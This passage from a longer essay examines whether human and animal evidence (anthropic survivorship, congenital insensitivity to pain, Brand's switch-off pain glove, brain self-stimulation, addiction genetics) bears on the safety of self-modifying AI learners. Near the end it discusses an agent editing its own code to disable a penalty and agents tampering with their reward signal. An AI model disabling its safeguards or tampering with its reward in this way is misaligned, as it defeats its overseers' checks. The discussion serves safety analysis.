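If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1 in 11. The true chance of an eruption, 0.5, is 5.5 times as high. This factor is larger for deadlier events and grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should place no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly have wiped us out.

One suggestion is to look for evidence that does not depend on our survival. For example, astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by observing other galaxies, where explosions would not have affected whether we exist. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, used the ages of planets in a similar way. If some cosmic process often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the process reached them. Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years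 after the Big Bang, so they inferred that such events happen less than once per billion years on average.

The shadow argument implies that our ancestry is a poor record of the dangers of self-modification, because it leaves out everyone who died childless, though it may include people who came close to ruin.

### Thomas's reply

Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow should make essentially no difference to our estimates. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would be alive whatever happened to Earth. Both know how often Earth's supervolcanoes have erupted and that no eruption has killed everyone. Jill can treat this record like a series of coin tosses and estimate the chance of an eruption from the frequency. Jack has the same information, except that he knows he is Jack and not Jill. This has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate.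 Jack could not have observed a fatal eruption, but Thomas holds that his estimate should depend on the evidence he has, not on the evidence he might have had.

Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but disputes what it means. If Jack already knew that the chance of an eruption was 0.5 per period, he should expect the record to show eruptions in only about 1 period in 11, because people are more likely to survive histories with few eruptions. But Jack actually knows the record and wants to infer the chance of an eruption from it.

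Suppose the record shows one eruption in 11 periods, and Jack is deciding whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11. With Q still at 0.1, the probability of surviving all 11 periods is about 0.0014 if the chance is 1/2 and 0.39 if it is 1/11, so survival alone favours the lower chance by about 281 to 1. Given survival, the record favours the higher chance by about 3.9 to 1, which is the effect emphasised in the shadow argument. Together, survival and the record favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1. One head in 11 coin tosses would give exactly the same odds between a 1/2 and a 1/11 chance of heads.

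Thomas accuses the shadow's defenders of looking only at the second step. He calls this base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes when interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is. He finds the same mistake in a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall of how long species like ours last. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried that this comparison was misleading, because a species may need a long time before any of its members can study its history. Thomas replies that we had to discover our long past from fossils and rocks, so we can use it as evidence like any other discovery.

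Thomas's reply is convincing for a single planet (the first row of the table above), but it is less clear what follows when there are many. Jill happens to live next door to Earth, so she resembles David when he picks his subjects young. If she had searched a million planets for one that was still inhabited, she would resemble David looking for centenarians, and finding Earth would teach her almost nothing about the danger. In the worked example, our position is like the neighbour's under self-indication and like the searcher's under self-sampling. Thomas prefers not to make ordinary reasoning about chances depend on the number of observers, but he acknowledges that this is controversial.

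Some researchers still defend the idea of an anthropic shadow. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, leaving at least millions of years. He is more worried that a catastrophe may be overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action could set it off. If he is right, a long record of survival is least reliable as evidence of safety when people start doing something new, including many kinds of self-modification.

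### Other animals and lucky steps

Our existence guarantees that one lineage of clever, self-altering animals survived, but not that any others did. Shulman and Bostrom make the corresponding point about intelligence, which our existence guarantees only in our own lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago and elephants about 100 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

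All these animals can injure themselves, and crows and elephants live long enough to have many chances to do so. If learning to act flexibly usually led animals to destroy themselves, we would not expect to find it in several distantly related groups. However, looking only at living species introduces the same bias as studying only centenarians. Most species that ever existed are extinct, and we can rarely tell from a fossil whether an animal's own behaviour contributed to the extinction.

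The groups are also only partly independent. Shulman and Bostrom warn that octopuses, crows and humans inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, and that later intelligence may have depended on some obscure feature of it that arose by luck. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, it may be a hard step from the level of a crow or chimpanzee, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain. Safety has three similar possibilities. Living safely with the power to alter oneself may be fairly easy, humans may have needed extra luck as their powers grew, or the wormlike ancestor may already have had a rare set of protections. In the last case, all its descendants would be safe for a reason that does not apply to machines.

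The timing of human evolution provides a little evidence about the second possibility. The economist Robin Hanson compared evolution to trying to pick five locks by trial and error within an hour, where we hear only about the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, a lock that normally takes a million years to pick will have taken about 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average, so we cannot tell from the time it took how hard it was. But the hard locks will be spread fairly evenly over the hour. Shulman and Bostrom use this to argue that at most one extremely improbable step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If people needed several new protections as their powers over themselves grew, then probably no more than one was that improbable. This method covers only innovations that had to appear, so we could still have been lucky to avoid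 disasters.

### Counting individual failures

The survivorship objection is much weaker for people alive today. Suppose researchers follow 100,000 people from the age of 20, and 1,000 of them have killed or permanently disabled themselves by the age of 50. The rate is 1%, and the researchers would still have been there to calculate it if it had been 50%. They can learn of cases from doctors, coroners and relatives. The count would have ordinary measurement problems, since a coroner may mistake a suicide for an accident, and no register lists people who have changed their own goals for the worse.

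Survivorship can therefore explain very little of why the dualists Hutter sees around him are healthy. If belief in an immaterial soul often led people to destroy their bodies, the people around them would have noticed. The evidence for premise 1, that humans rarely ruin themselves, comes mainly from individuals and does not depend on how many other lineages failed.

The same evidence cannot show how dangerous self-modification would be for a learner without human protections. The 100,000 people all inherited much the same dispositions from the same ancestors, so they are not independent tests of that danger. If those ancestors were lucky, everyone in the study has benefited. A better test would be to find people born without one particular protection and compare how often they harm themselves with how often everyone else does.

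## Pain as an inherited safeguard

People who have never felt pain lack one protection but keep most of the others, so comparing them with everyone else helps test premise 3. They harm themselves far more often, as we would expect if the premise is right.

### Life without pain

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes research that began with a ten-year-old boy in northern Pakistan who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house. The researchers then studied six children, aged 4 to 14, from three other families in the region, none of whom had ever felt pain in any part of the body. The children could feel touch, pressure and tickling and tell hot food from cold, and their parents, teachers and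 doctors considered them normally intelligent.

All six had injured their lips or tongue by biting themselves before they turned four, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had suffered broken bones or bone infections, which adults discovered only because the child was limping or had stopped using a limb.

Mutations in a single gene, SCN9A, caused the condition. The gene codes for a channel that helps pain-sensing nerve cells fire, and each family had a different mutation that cut the protein short. In cultured cells, the normal gene produced a current more than 60 times as large as any of the mutated versions, which produced no more current than was found in cells without the gene. A child needs two faulty copies to lose the sense of pain, and the parents, who had one each, felt pain normally. The condition can therefore persist at a low rate, like other harmful recessive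 conditions.

Cox, Sheynin and colleagues (2010), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, describe three Bedouin sisters aged 15, 5 and 3 with mutations in the same gene. They had burns, fractures and amputated toes, and had bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth.

A related disorder, congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (CIPA), also prevents sweating. As *Silent Suffering* explains, its usual cause is a mutation in the gene NTRK1. Developing pain neurons need a growth factor to survive. Without a working NTRK1 receptor, they cannot respond to it, so they die. CIPA is extremely rare. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* reports fewer than 300 well-documented cases.

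The death rate from these conditions is less clear. According to the same dental report, older observations suggested that nearly 20% of children with CIPA died before age three, though outcomes have since improved a lot. But children with CIPA also cannot sweat and can die of overheating, so we cannot attribute all those deaths to missing pain. CIPA can also affect the mind. Two of the three patients in *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* tended to mutilate themselves, and both had an intellectual disability.

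The SCN9A mutations provide a better test because they don't affect sweating or intelligence. In 2006 Cox and colleagues knew of no increase in early deaths in the affected families, but the six children they examined were too young to show much about adult survival. The children also had modern medical care. A bone infection that antibiotics can cure today might well have killed a child 50,000 years ago, so modern death rates probably understate how much the condition reduced survival among our ancestors, which nobody has measured.

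Partial insensitivity to pain causes less damage than total insensitivity. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, describes an Italian family, the Marsilis, with a mutation that dulls pain without abolishing it. They feel pain from an injury only briefly. They break bones and collect scars, but they avoid the worst injuries of people who feel no pain. Jo Cameron, a Scotswoman with mutations affecting the body's own cannabis-like chemicals, regularly burns or cuts herself doing housework. As a child she broke her arm roller-skating and did not get it treated until it had begun to heal at an odd angle. Her son has one of her two mutations and often scalds his mouth. Cameron's case is harder to interpret than the Marsilis' because mutations of this kind also seem to reduce anxiety and make people forgetful, and either effect could cause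 accidents.

Doctors are most likely to hear about people who get hurt, so case reports probably exaggerate the danger. *Case Report* describes a 37-year-old woman with the SCN9A condition who had burns, minor fractures and injuries to her eyes and tongue as a child, but little else notable in her medical history until she had a baby. Her history is compatible with natural selection against the condition, because selection depends on average outcomes across many people.

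### Feeling pain without minding it

Pain alerts people to damage and makes them want it to stop. These two functions usually go together, but drugs and brain injuries can separate them. Patients who receive morphine after a pain has begun often report that it is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it, and people who have had a lobotomy report much the same. Gwern also cites a German stroke patient with the reverse problem. He could no longer feel heat normally on one side of his body, but he became agitated when researchers applied enough heat to his arm. He called the feeling clearly unpleasant but could not describe it as pain or burning.

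People with pain asymbolia recognise a painful stimulus but do not seem to care about it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first patient in 1928. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, she could tell sharp objects from dull ones all over her body but did not recognise painful stimuli as unpleasant, and she injured herself. When the doctors pricked or pinched her, she never pulled her arm away with any force. Schilder had documented eleven cases by 1930, according to *Pain asymbolia*, and doctors have reported only about 30 in all.

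The most relevant evidence comes from six patients whom Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described in 1988. The patients could still accurately sense damage to their bodies, but *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* quotes the 1988 finding that they "seemed incapable of learning appropriate escape or protective behaviors". This suggests that sensing damage accurately is not enough to keep people safe.

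But their brain damage may have taken away more than the unpleasantness of pain. Five of the six also did not react to verbal threats, which a loss of pain would not explain by itself. Doctors tested all six soon after their strokes. Berthier's team linked the condition to the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, but *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the damage often spread well beyond it and that nobody had replicated the finding. These objections mainly concern which part of the brain is responsible. Even so, six stroke patients are weak evidence for a general claim about what people need in order to learn caution.

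### Brand's artificial pain system

Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy in India and later in Louisiana, tried to build a replacement for pain. When he began his work, most doctors believed that leprosy made flesh rot and fall off. Hektoen International (2017) recounts that Brand saw his patients walk on terribly wounded feet and put their hands into live coals. He concluded that the disease destroys nerves and that patients then destroy their own fingers and toes through ordinary use. Some had lost all their toes because their shoes were too tight, whereas people who could feel the pain would have loosened the shoes or changed how they walked.

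If missing warnings caused the damage, artificial ones might prevent it, so Brand's team of scientists and engineers built gloves and socks with sensors that measured pressure and heat and warned the wearer of danger. By Gwern's account, which draws on Brand's memoir, the patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on brought an immediate benefit.

The team then replaced the warning with an electric shock. Brand described the result in a 1978 interview with Philip Yancey, which Christianity Today republished as *God's Astounding Laws of Nature* (2003). A patient who turned a screwdriver too hard would get a shock from the glove, switch the system off, finish the dangerous task and switch it back on. Patients apparently thought the glove was worth wearing in general, but made an exception whenever it interfered with a task.

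Knowing about the damage was therefore not enough, and neither was a penalty that the patients could remove. Brand decided that a useful system needed either no off switch or one the patient could not reach.

Brand gave no count of how many patients behaved like this or how often. The metal and electronic parts of his equipment also wore out after a few hundred uses, whereas a pain cell has to work millions of times, and Brand gave this as one reason for abandoning the project. Patients might have taken a reliable device more seriously. They had also lost their sense of pain through illness, often after years of feeling it, so they may have reacted differently from someone who never had it. Still, the experiment separates information from compulsion more clearly than the stroke cases do, since nothing suggests that Brand's patients had lost the ability to understand a threat.

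### Why a planner might need a cost it cannot cancel

Gwern argues that people need pain because they plan badly. A plan depends on guesses about what will happen and how good it will be, and a person who relies on those guesses alone has no protection when they are wrong. Pain signals the state of skin, muscles and joints regardless of what the person expected, and it is unpleasant enough that they have to take it into account. In Gwern's scheme, pain is therefore a dependable, though slow, check on a learner that is fast but makes mistakes.

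Suppose a mechanic values finishing a job at 10 units, and carrying on has a 10% chance of causing an injury valued at −300. The expected loss is 30, so the mechanic ought to stop. But the mechanic believes the chance is only 2%, which makes the expected loss seem to be 6 and carrying on seem worth 4. A warning light will change the decision only if it raises the mechanic's estimate of the chance above 3.3%. If carrying on also causes pain valued at −25, its apparent value falls to −21, and the mechanic stops while still believing the chance of injury is 2%.

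The mechanic can still bear the pain for a good enough reason. If pulling a trapped hand free would save the mechanic's life, which is worth 1,000, a pain penalty of 25 will not prevent it. But the mechanic cannot decide that the pain no longer counts, as Brand's patients could by switching off the shock. Switching it off reduces the penalty from 25 to zero, so carrying on looks worth 4 again.

The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella imagined a creature with no such conflict. If it had to cross burning sand to reach water, the crossing would feel good, because crossing was the right thing to do. Gwern asks what happens if the creature is wrong and there is no water. It would go on enjoying the run until the sand crippled it. Curiosity would make things worse, because few experiences are as novel as a serious injury. (The anvil problem raises a similar worry.)

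Gwern allows that a superintelligent machine able to foresee every injury might not need pain, and neither would an amoeba with no real choices to make. The human record is therefore evidence only about whether planners roughly as fallible as humans need pain.

### Learned caution and compulsive injury

Several cases fit Gwern's account poorly. One is a British girl in Cox and colleagues' 2010 paper who could not feel pain. She began biting her fingers at six months old but had stopped by the age of five, because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. The sight of blood upset her, which may have given her another reason to be careful. The older children in Pakistan had also worked out which events ought to hurt, and pretended to be in pain after football tackles.

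These children show that explanation can replace part of what pain does, at least for habits that adults can see and correct repeatedly. It works less well for injuries that nobody notices. When the British girl broke a bone in her foot at four, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and nobody X-rayed the foot for weeks. Brand had more success changing his patients' surroundings than warning them, and he spent much of his later career designing shoes and tools for people who could not feel damage.

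Boys with Lesch-Nyhan syndrome, by contrast, injure themselves even though they appear to feel pain. Michael Lesch and William Nyhan described this rare inherited disorder, which almost always affects boys, in two brothers in 1964. A missing enzyme causes uric acid to build up and disturbs the brain's control of movement and behaviour. Many of the boys bite their lips and fingers severely enough to destroy them. Gwern tentatively groups the syndrome with asymbolia, but doctors generally find that the boys do feel pain. The boys cry out when they bite themselves, and many ask their carers to tie their hands, which calms them.

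These boys feel pain, are bothered by it and want to stop, but wanting to avoid an action does not keep them from doing it. Pain can protect only a learner whose behaviour responds to bad consequences, so it is one part of a larger safeguard.

### The price of an alarm without a switch

Because people cannot turn pain off, they also feel it when it is useless. Brand thought this was the one fair complaint against pain, and guessed that less than 1% of pain was beyond control. He gave no data, and his great admiration for pain may have influenced his guess. The Spectator (1969) explained to general readers that an injury that would be trivial elsewhere causes disproportionate pain when it puts pressure on a bundle of nerves near the spine.

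Pain without injury can be inherited. Some SCN9A mutations make the channel overactive instead of disabling it, causing attacks of severe burning pain in the hands and feet, or in the eyes, jaw and rectum. Even the 37-year-old woman who had never felt normal pain developed nerve pain after giving birth.

Chronic pain is a serious objection to calling pain well designed, but a weaker one to the claim that selection favoured it. In the mechanic's case, pain causes a loss of 25 and prevents an expected loss of 30. If a safe task hurt just as much, the loss of 25 would bring no benefit. Such false alarms would still persist under selection as long as they reduced the number of surviving children by less than the injuries prevented by real alarms would have. Much chronic pain also comes late in life, when it has little effect on how many children a person has.

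### Does the harm show where pain came from?

The harm caused by lacking a safeguard shows what the safeguard does now, but is very little evidence of how it originated. Someone who forgot that a red light means stop would probably not live long in a city, yet nobody inherits that knowledge. Brand studied the damage caused by a lack of pain as closely as anyone, and he attributed the origin of the pain system to God's careful design.

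Other evidence that pain is inherited comes from genetics. Mutations in the gene SCN9A can leave people unable to feel pain from birth, and *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* reports more than 30 such mutations. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs* describes two dogs from one litter with a variant in the same gene. Neither reacted to painful stimuli, and they had fractures and burns. If pain depends on the same gene in dogs and people, that dependence probably evolved long before humans did.

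The best evidence for selection is how closely pain matches the dangers our ancestors faced. Brand noticed that the foot, which has to withstand constant pounding, is fairly insensitive, while an eyelash touching the eye is enough to make a person blink. A conscious patient feels nothing when a surgeon burns a loop of gut with a hot wire, but a blocked gut causes agony. Blockages threatened people long before there were surgeons with hot wires, so selection could favor pain that warned of them, whereas a designer might have protected the gut against hot wires too.

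Pain does not protect animals from some hazards that selection had less opportunity to act on. In Science 2.0's *Wanted: Pain Engineers*, the cognitive scientist Mark Changizi describes hollows in the ground where natural gas collects. The gas does not hurt, so animals get no warning. One wanders in and dies, a second comes to eat it and dies too, and eventually dozens of bodies lie there.

An inherited capacity for pain may still need experience before it protects anyone. Psychologists raised Scottish terriers in isolation and then held burning matches to their noses. Apart from reflex movements, seven of the ten dogs made no attempt to escape, and three of those seven kept putting their noses back into the flame. One dog hit its head on low water pipes more than 30 times in an hour without any sign of pain. Strong electric shocks upset all of them, so they had not completely lost the capacity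 for pain. Presumably they had never learned what a flame or a pipe could do to them. Children may likewise need a few small burns, or a watchful parent, to become careful around fires.

### What an engineered penalty would have to measure

Wyeth's substitute for pain was a set of sensors that lower a robot's reward when its body is at risk. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent with a single goal might avoid damaging itself even without such a penalty, but that including one would be wise. One reader objected that engineers would first have to explain to AIXI what its body is. Wyeth answered that they would not, because the sensors determine what counts as its body.

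That answer is right about the learner, but engineers still have to decide what to sense. In *An experimental device to provide substitute tactile sensation from the anaesthetic hand* (1969), Pfeiffer, Rhode and Fabric converted the pressure on numb fingers into a sound whose pitch depended on that pressure. Pressure is easy to measure, but it is only a stand-in for damage. Brand's patients lost toes to shoes that pressed gently for hours, so a sensor that responded only to hard blows would have missed the danger. A good penalty would need to account for how long a strain lasts and how much each part can bear, and it would have to start before the damage is permanent.

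It would also have to cover dangers nobody has met before. Changizi wants engineers to create "smart pain" for modern hazards. In the version of the essay published by the IASP, an association of pain researchers, he suggests, for example, a car that shocks the driver on the left or right side when it comes within inches of an obstacle on that side. Each such device protects against the hazard its designer had in mind. Evolved pain also protects against particular hazards, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years to add more of them.

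It also matters whether the signal is a reward or a penalty. Gwern relays a warning from the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert that a machine rewarded for escaping injury has a reason to seek out danger so that it can escape again. The signal must therefore penalize being in danger, without rewarding escape.

For a robot, engineers could at least start by measuring heat, strain and the condition of the computer that runs it. A program that moves between rented servers has no body to monitor, and losing one server may not harm it. The damage that matters might be a corrupted memory or an altered goal, which physical sensors would not detect. To penalise a harmful change to the program's goals, engineers would need a test that can distinguish it from ordinary learning.

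Even a perfect measurement would not solve the problem that defeated Brand's glove, which was that the wearer could switch it off. People cannot easily disconnect their own pain nerves, although their use of opium shows how eager they are to dull pain. An agent that can edit its own code may be able to disable the penalty directly, and it has the same reason to do so as the man with the screwdriver whenever the penalty keeps it from something it values more.

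## Reward tampering in animals and humans: brain stimulation, drugs and alcohol genes

Brand's patients switched off an artificial penalty because it got in their way, whereas a heroin user switches on a reward without doing anything to earn it. Few people do this to the point of ruin, and anyone making the selection argument needs to explain why. In *How Likely Is Wireheading?*, Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, asked whether reward tampering is rare only because selection removed the animals prone to it, or would also be rare in newly made minds. He leaned towards the second answer but said he was not confident of it.

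### Tomasik's reasons

Tomasik thinks reward tampering is rare partly because simple animals don't know that reward is a signal in their nerves. They learn which actions tend to bring reward, but can tamper with the signal only by accident, for instance by eating a plant that contains a drug. A light-seeking robot might similarly stay pressed against a lamp for ever. His explanation relies partly on natural selection, since he expects evolution to favour animals that find a drug less rewarding if they often come across it. He also thinks a learner needs boredom, or rewards that shrink with repetition, because otherwise it could keep exploiting a single source of reward until it died of thirst.

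Animals with more complex minds get some of their reward from what they believe, and beliefs are hard to fake. An animal running from a predator cannot calm itself by deciding that it is on a beach, because its brain has no wiring for rewriting beliefs at will. People get around this through wishful thinking, or by joining a group they expect to persuade them.

Tomasik's remaining reason is that agents that understand how to tamper and could do it should not want to if they care about things outside themselves. He adapts Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that would make you believe that you, your family and the world were perfectly happy. Suppose a parent counts their own happiness in full and that of each of two children at half weight, and all three are at 6. The total is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. In the machine the parent would be at 10, but the neglected children would fall to 1 each,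 for a total of 11, so the parent refuses. Once inside, the parent would believe that the children were also at 10 and would put the total at 20. The choice therefore depends on whether the agent judges the change by the beliefs it has before making it or by those it will have afterwards.

This reason would not have restrained the agents that Ring and Orseau expected to use their delusion box, because those agents' goals were defined by their own inputs. It protects only an agent that cares about the world, judges tampering in advance and then acts on its judgement. People seem to meet the first two conditions, but experiments that gave animals and people direct access to their own reward circuits suggest that people meet the third less reliably.

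### Rats with a lever

James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University described the first such experiment in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that for three hours each press sent current into the rat's brain, and for the next 30 minutes the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted how many contained at least one press. If the rat pressed more often with the current on, they considered stimulation at that spot rewarding. With electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, rats stimulated themselves regularly for as long as they could. At other spots the current made no difference, and at some the rats did everything they could to avoid it.

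Later experiments measured how much rats would endure for the stimulation. Some of Olds's rats pressed the lever as often as 5,000 times an hour and kept going for 24 hours without rest, according to the textbook caption *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that ran uphill over hurdles or crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and some that pressed until they collapsed from exhaustion. It also relates an unpublished story about macaques that would not let go of the control at the end of a session. The experimenter could not pull it from a monkey's grip until a mechanic on the air-force base rigged up a motor built for retracting landing gear.

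The most alarming result comes from Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. For about an hour a day, hungry rats could press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session stimulating themselves that they starved. The short session made the choice unusually harsh, since time spent eating was time without stimulation and the rats could not eat later. Even so, hunger, fatigue and whatever boredom evolution gave rats did not keep these rats alive.

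The rats' ancestors had never encountered a lever that sent electric current to the brain. Animals want food less as they fill up, which normally limits how long they pursue it, but the current does not make a rat full, so this limit does not apply. The rats show that selection for sensible behaviour around food, water and mates does not automatically produce sensible behaviour around the reward signal.

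### The human cases

Few people have had a comparable way to stimulate their own brains, and most of the early cases come from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a 1963 experiment in which Heath's group implanted electrodes in eight structures of a 35-year-old man's brain. They gave him a lever and a button, and varied which electrode each device activated.

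Heath's most notorious patient was B-19, a 24-year-old gay man with depression. Heath also hoped to make him heterosexual, which doctors now recognise as unethical. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 stimulated his own brain some 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended.

A 1986 case report, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), is more informative because the patient had the device at home for years. She was 48, and doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The current also aroused her sexually, and at her worst she used the device all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She kept using it through episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. The finger she turned the dial with developed a chronic sore, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger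 current. At times she begged others to limit her access, then demanded the device back soon after.

She had every protection on Tomasik's list except ignorance and lack of access. She had a family, she could see what the stimulation was doing to her, and in calmer moments she judged that she should stop. Her request resembles that of the boys with Lesch-Nyhan syndrome who ask their carers to tie their hands.

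These cases are too few to show how often people would behave like this. All the patients were ill before they got electrodes, and, as with insensitivity to pain, case reports probably overrepresent the worst outcomes. The effect of stimulation also depends heavily on where the electrodes are. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, describe patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward, who usually could not tell whether the current was on. During stimulation, one of them remarked that he had never visited Cologne Cathedral, and he went there the day after his operation.

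### Wanting without liking

Olds called the spots he had found "pleasure centers", but it is doubtful that most of them produce much pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach reread Heath's reports and found no quotation of B-19 saying that the stimulation felt good. The descriptions of pleasure are Heath's. The current clearly made B-19 want more stimulation and more sex. Heath wrote in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* that patients would stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

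Kent Berridge had come to this question by studying rats. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so an observer can estimate how much they like a food separately from how hard they work for it. In a 1991 experiment with Elliot Valenstein, stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but they licked their lips no more than before and, if anything, gaped more. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which rats had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain regions concerned. These rats never ate or drank of their own accord, yet they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths.

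Robinson and Berridge infer that dopamine drives wanting and that other chemical systems produce liking. In their theory, repeated drug use makes vulnerable people's dopamine systems overreact to anything associated with the drug. They may want the drug more and more without enjoying it more, and the change can last for years after they stop taking it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were pressing the two buttons equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

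This is a problem for the idea that a sensible agent will refuse to tamper with its own reward. Tomasik's parent rejects the machine after considering what it would do to the family. Many addicts have considered the same harms, reached the same conclusion and sincerely want to quit, but that conclusion doesn't determine what they do. A protection that relies on judgement can fail if the tampering acts directly on motivation.

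### Who becomes addicted

Unlike the rats at the lever, most people who try an addictive drug do not become compulsive users. Robinson and Berridge put the addiction rate at 25–40% among people who try heroin, and the rate of problematic use at under 4% among patients prescribed opioids for pain. Many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own in their thirties or forties. The gap between the two opioid rates shows that the risk depends heavily on who takes the drug and why, so neither rate measures inborn resistance.

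Rats show a similar pattern, even though they have no jobs, families or police to restrain them. In *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits*, researchers trained rats to work for cocaine and then gave them mild electric shocks for seeking it. Only 18% kept seeking it despite the shocks, and these rats formed a distinct group. A mild shock is much less serious than ruin, but some animals clearly have more protection than others.

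Part of that difference is heritable, since researchers have been able to breed rats for high and low rates of self-stimulation. In *Consummatory responses to taste stimuli in rats* (1981), the pair of lines that differed most in self-stimulation also differed most in how much saccharin solution they drank, while all the lines drank similar amounts of bitter quinine solution. The saccharin difference was present before puberty, according to *Saccharin preferences in prepubertal male and female rats* (1982), though again in only one of the two populations from which the lines were bred. Gross-Isseroff, Cohen and Shavit (1992), in *Comparison of μ opioid receptors in brains of rats*, found that the high and low lines from that population had different densities of opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens.

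If the same sensitivity to reward makes a rat seek both sweet food and brain stimulation, selection against reward tampering would also weaken its drive to find food. This would harm an animal that has to find ripe fruit, with no offsetting benefit if it never encounters an electrode.

A narrower protection would have fewer drawbacks. Eid, Pullmann and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Heritability of Aversive Learning Influences on Cocaine-Seeking and Punishment Resistance*, studied one that depends on the unpleasant crash after cocaine's pleasant effect, which fades within minutes. In their experiment, 48 rats ran down a 170 cm corridor to receive an infusion of cocaine. Over seven trials, many of the rats slowed down and some kept turning back halfway, whereas rats running for salt water stayed fast. The researchers then bred slow rats with each other and fast rats with each other. After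 two generations, the offspring of the slow line took 12 times as long to reach the cocaine as the offspring of the fast line.

They estimated the heritability of this reluctance at 0.49, so if two parents were on average 100 seconds slower than the population, their offspring would be about 49 seconds slower. A second experiment, with more genetically varied rats, gave 0.63. Both estimates rest on very few breeding pairs. The researchers also did not swap litters between mothers, so they could not rule out that a slow mother affects her pups by how she treats them.

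The protection was surprisingly specific. Rats from the slow line were no quicker than the others to give up pressing for food when each pellet came with an electric shock. One inbred strain tolerated stronger shocks than any other, yet was slow to run for cocaine. Aversion to one drug also need not extend to another. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes rodents bred to drink either a lot of methamphetamine or very little. The two groups differed in how unpleasant they found methamphetamine, but not in how unpleasant they found cocaine.

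### Alcohol and the enzymes that break it down

Cocaine is too recent for natural selection to have made humans much more resistant to it. Alcohol is thousands of years older, and two common gene variants make some people much less likely to become dependent on it.

The liver breaks alcohol down in two main steps. The enzyme alcohol dehydrogenase turns it into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then a second enzyme, aldehyde dehydrogenase, turns the acetaldehyde into harmless acetate. One variant of the gene ADH1B produces a much faster version of the first enzyme. A variant of the gene ALDH2 produces a version of the second enzyme that barely works. When people with the ALDH2 variant drink, acetaldehyde builds up and soon causes a red face, a racing heart and often nausea. Biologists are less sure how the fast ADH1B enzyme protects people, because acetaldehyde in the blood rises little if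 the second enzyme works normally.

Both variants have large effects on dependence by the standards of psychiatric genetics. In pooled studies of East Asian populations, one copy of the ALDH2 variant reduces the odds of alcohol dependence to roughly a quarter, and people with two copies almost never become dependent. Laura Bierut and colleagues reported in 2012 that European and African Americans with the fast version of ADH1B had about a third of the usual odds.

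Like Brand's glove, the inherited ALDH2 variant makes a harmful action unpleasant straight away. Doctors can produce the same reaction with the drug disulfiram, which blocks the second enzyme, but patients who want to drink often stop taking it. People with the variant can't turn it off, but they can drink despite the discomfort. In 1994 Susumu Higuchi and colleagues published genetic tests of 1,300 Japanese alcoholics, none of whom had two copies of the variant. People with one copy made up 2.5% of those treated in 1979, 8% in 1986 and 13% in 1992, in a country where roughly a third of people have one copy. Genes could not have changed in 13 years, so the increase must have come from changes in how people drank or in who sought treatment.

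### Did drinking drive the selection?

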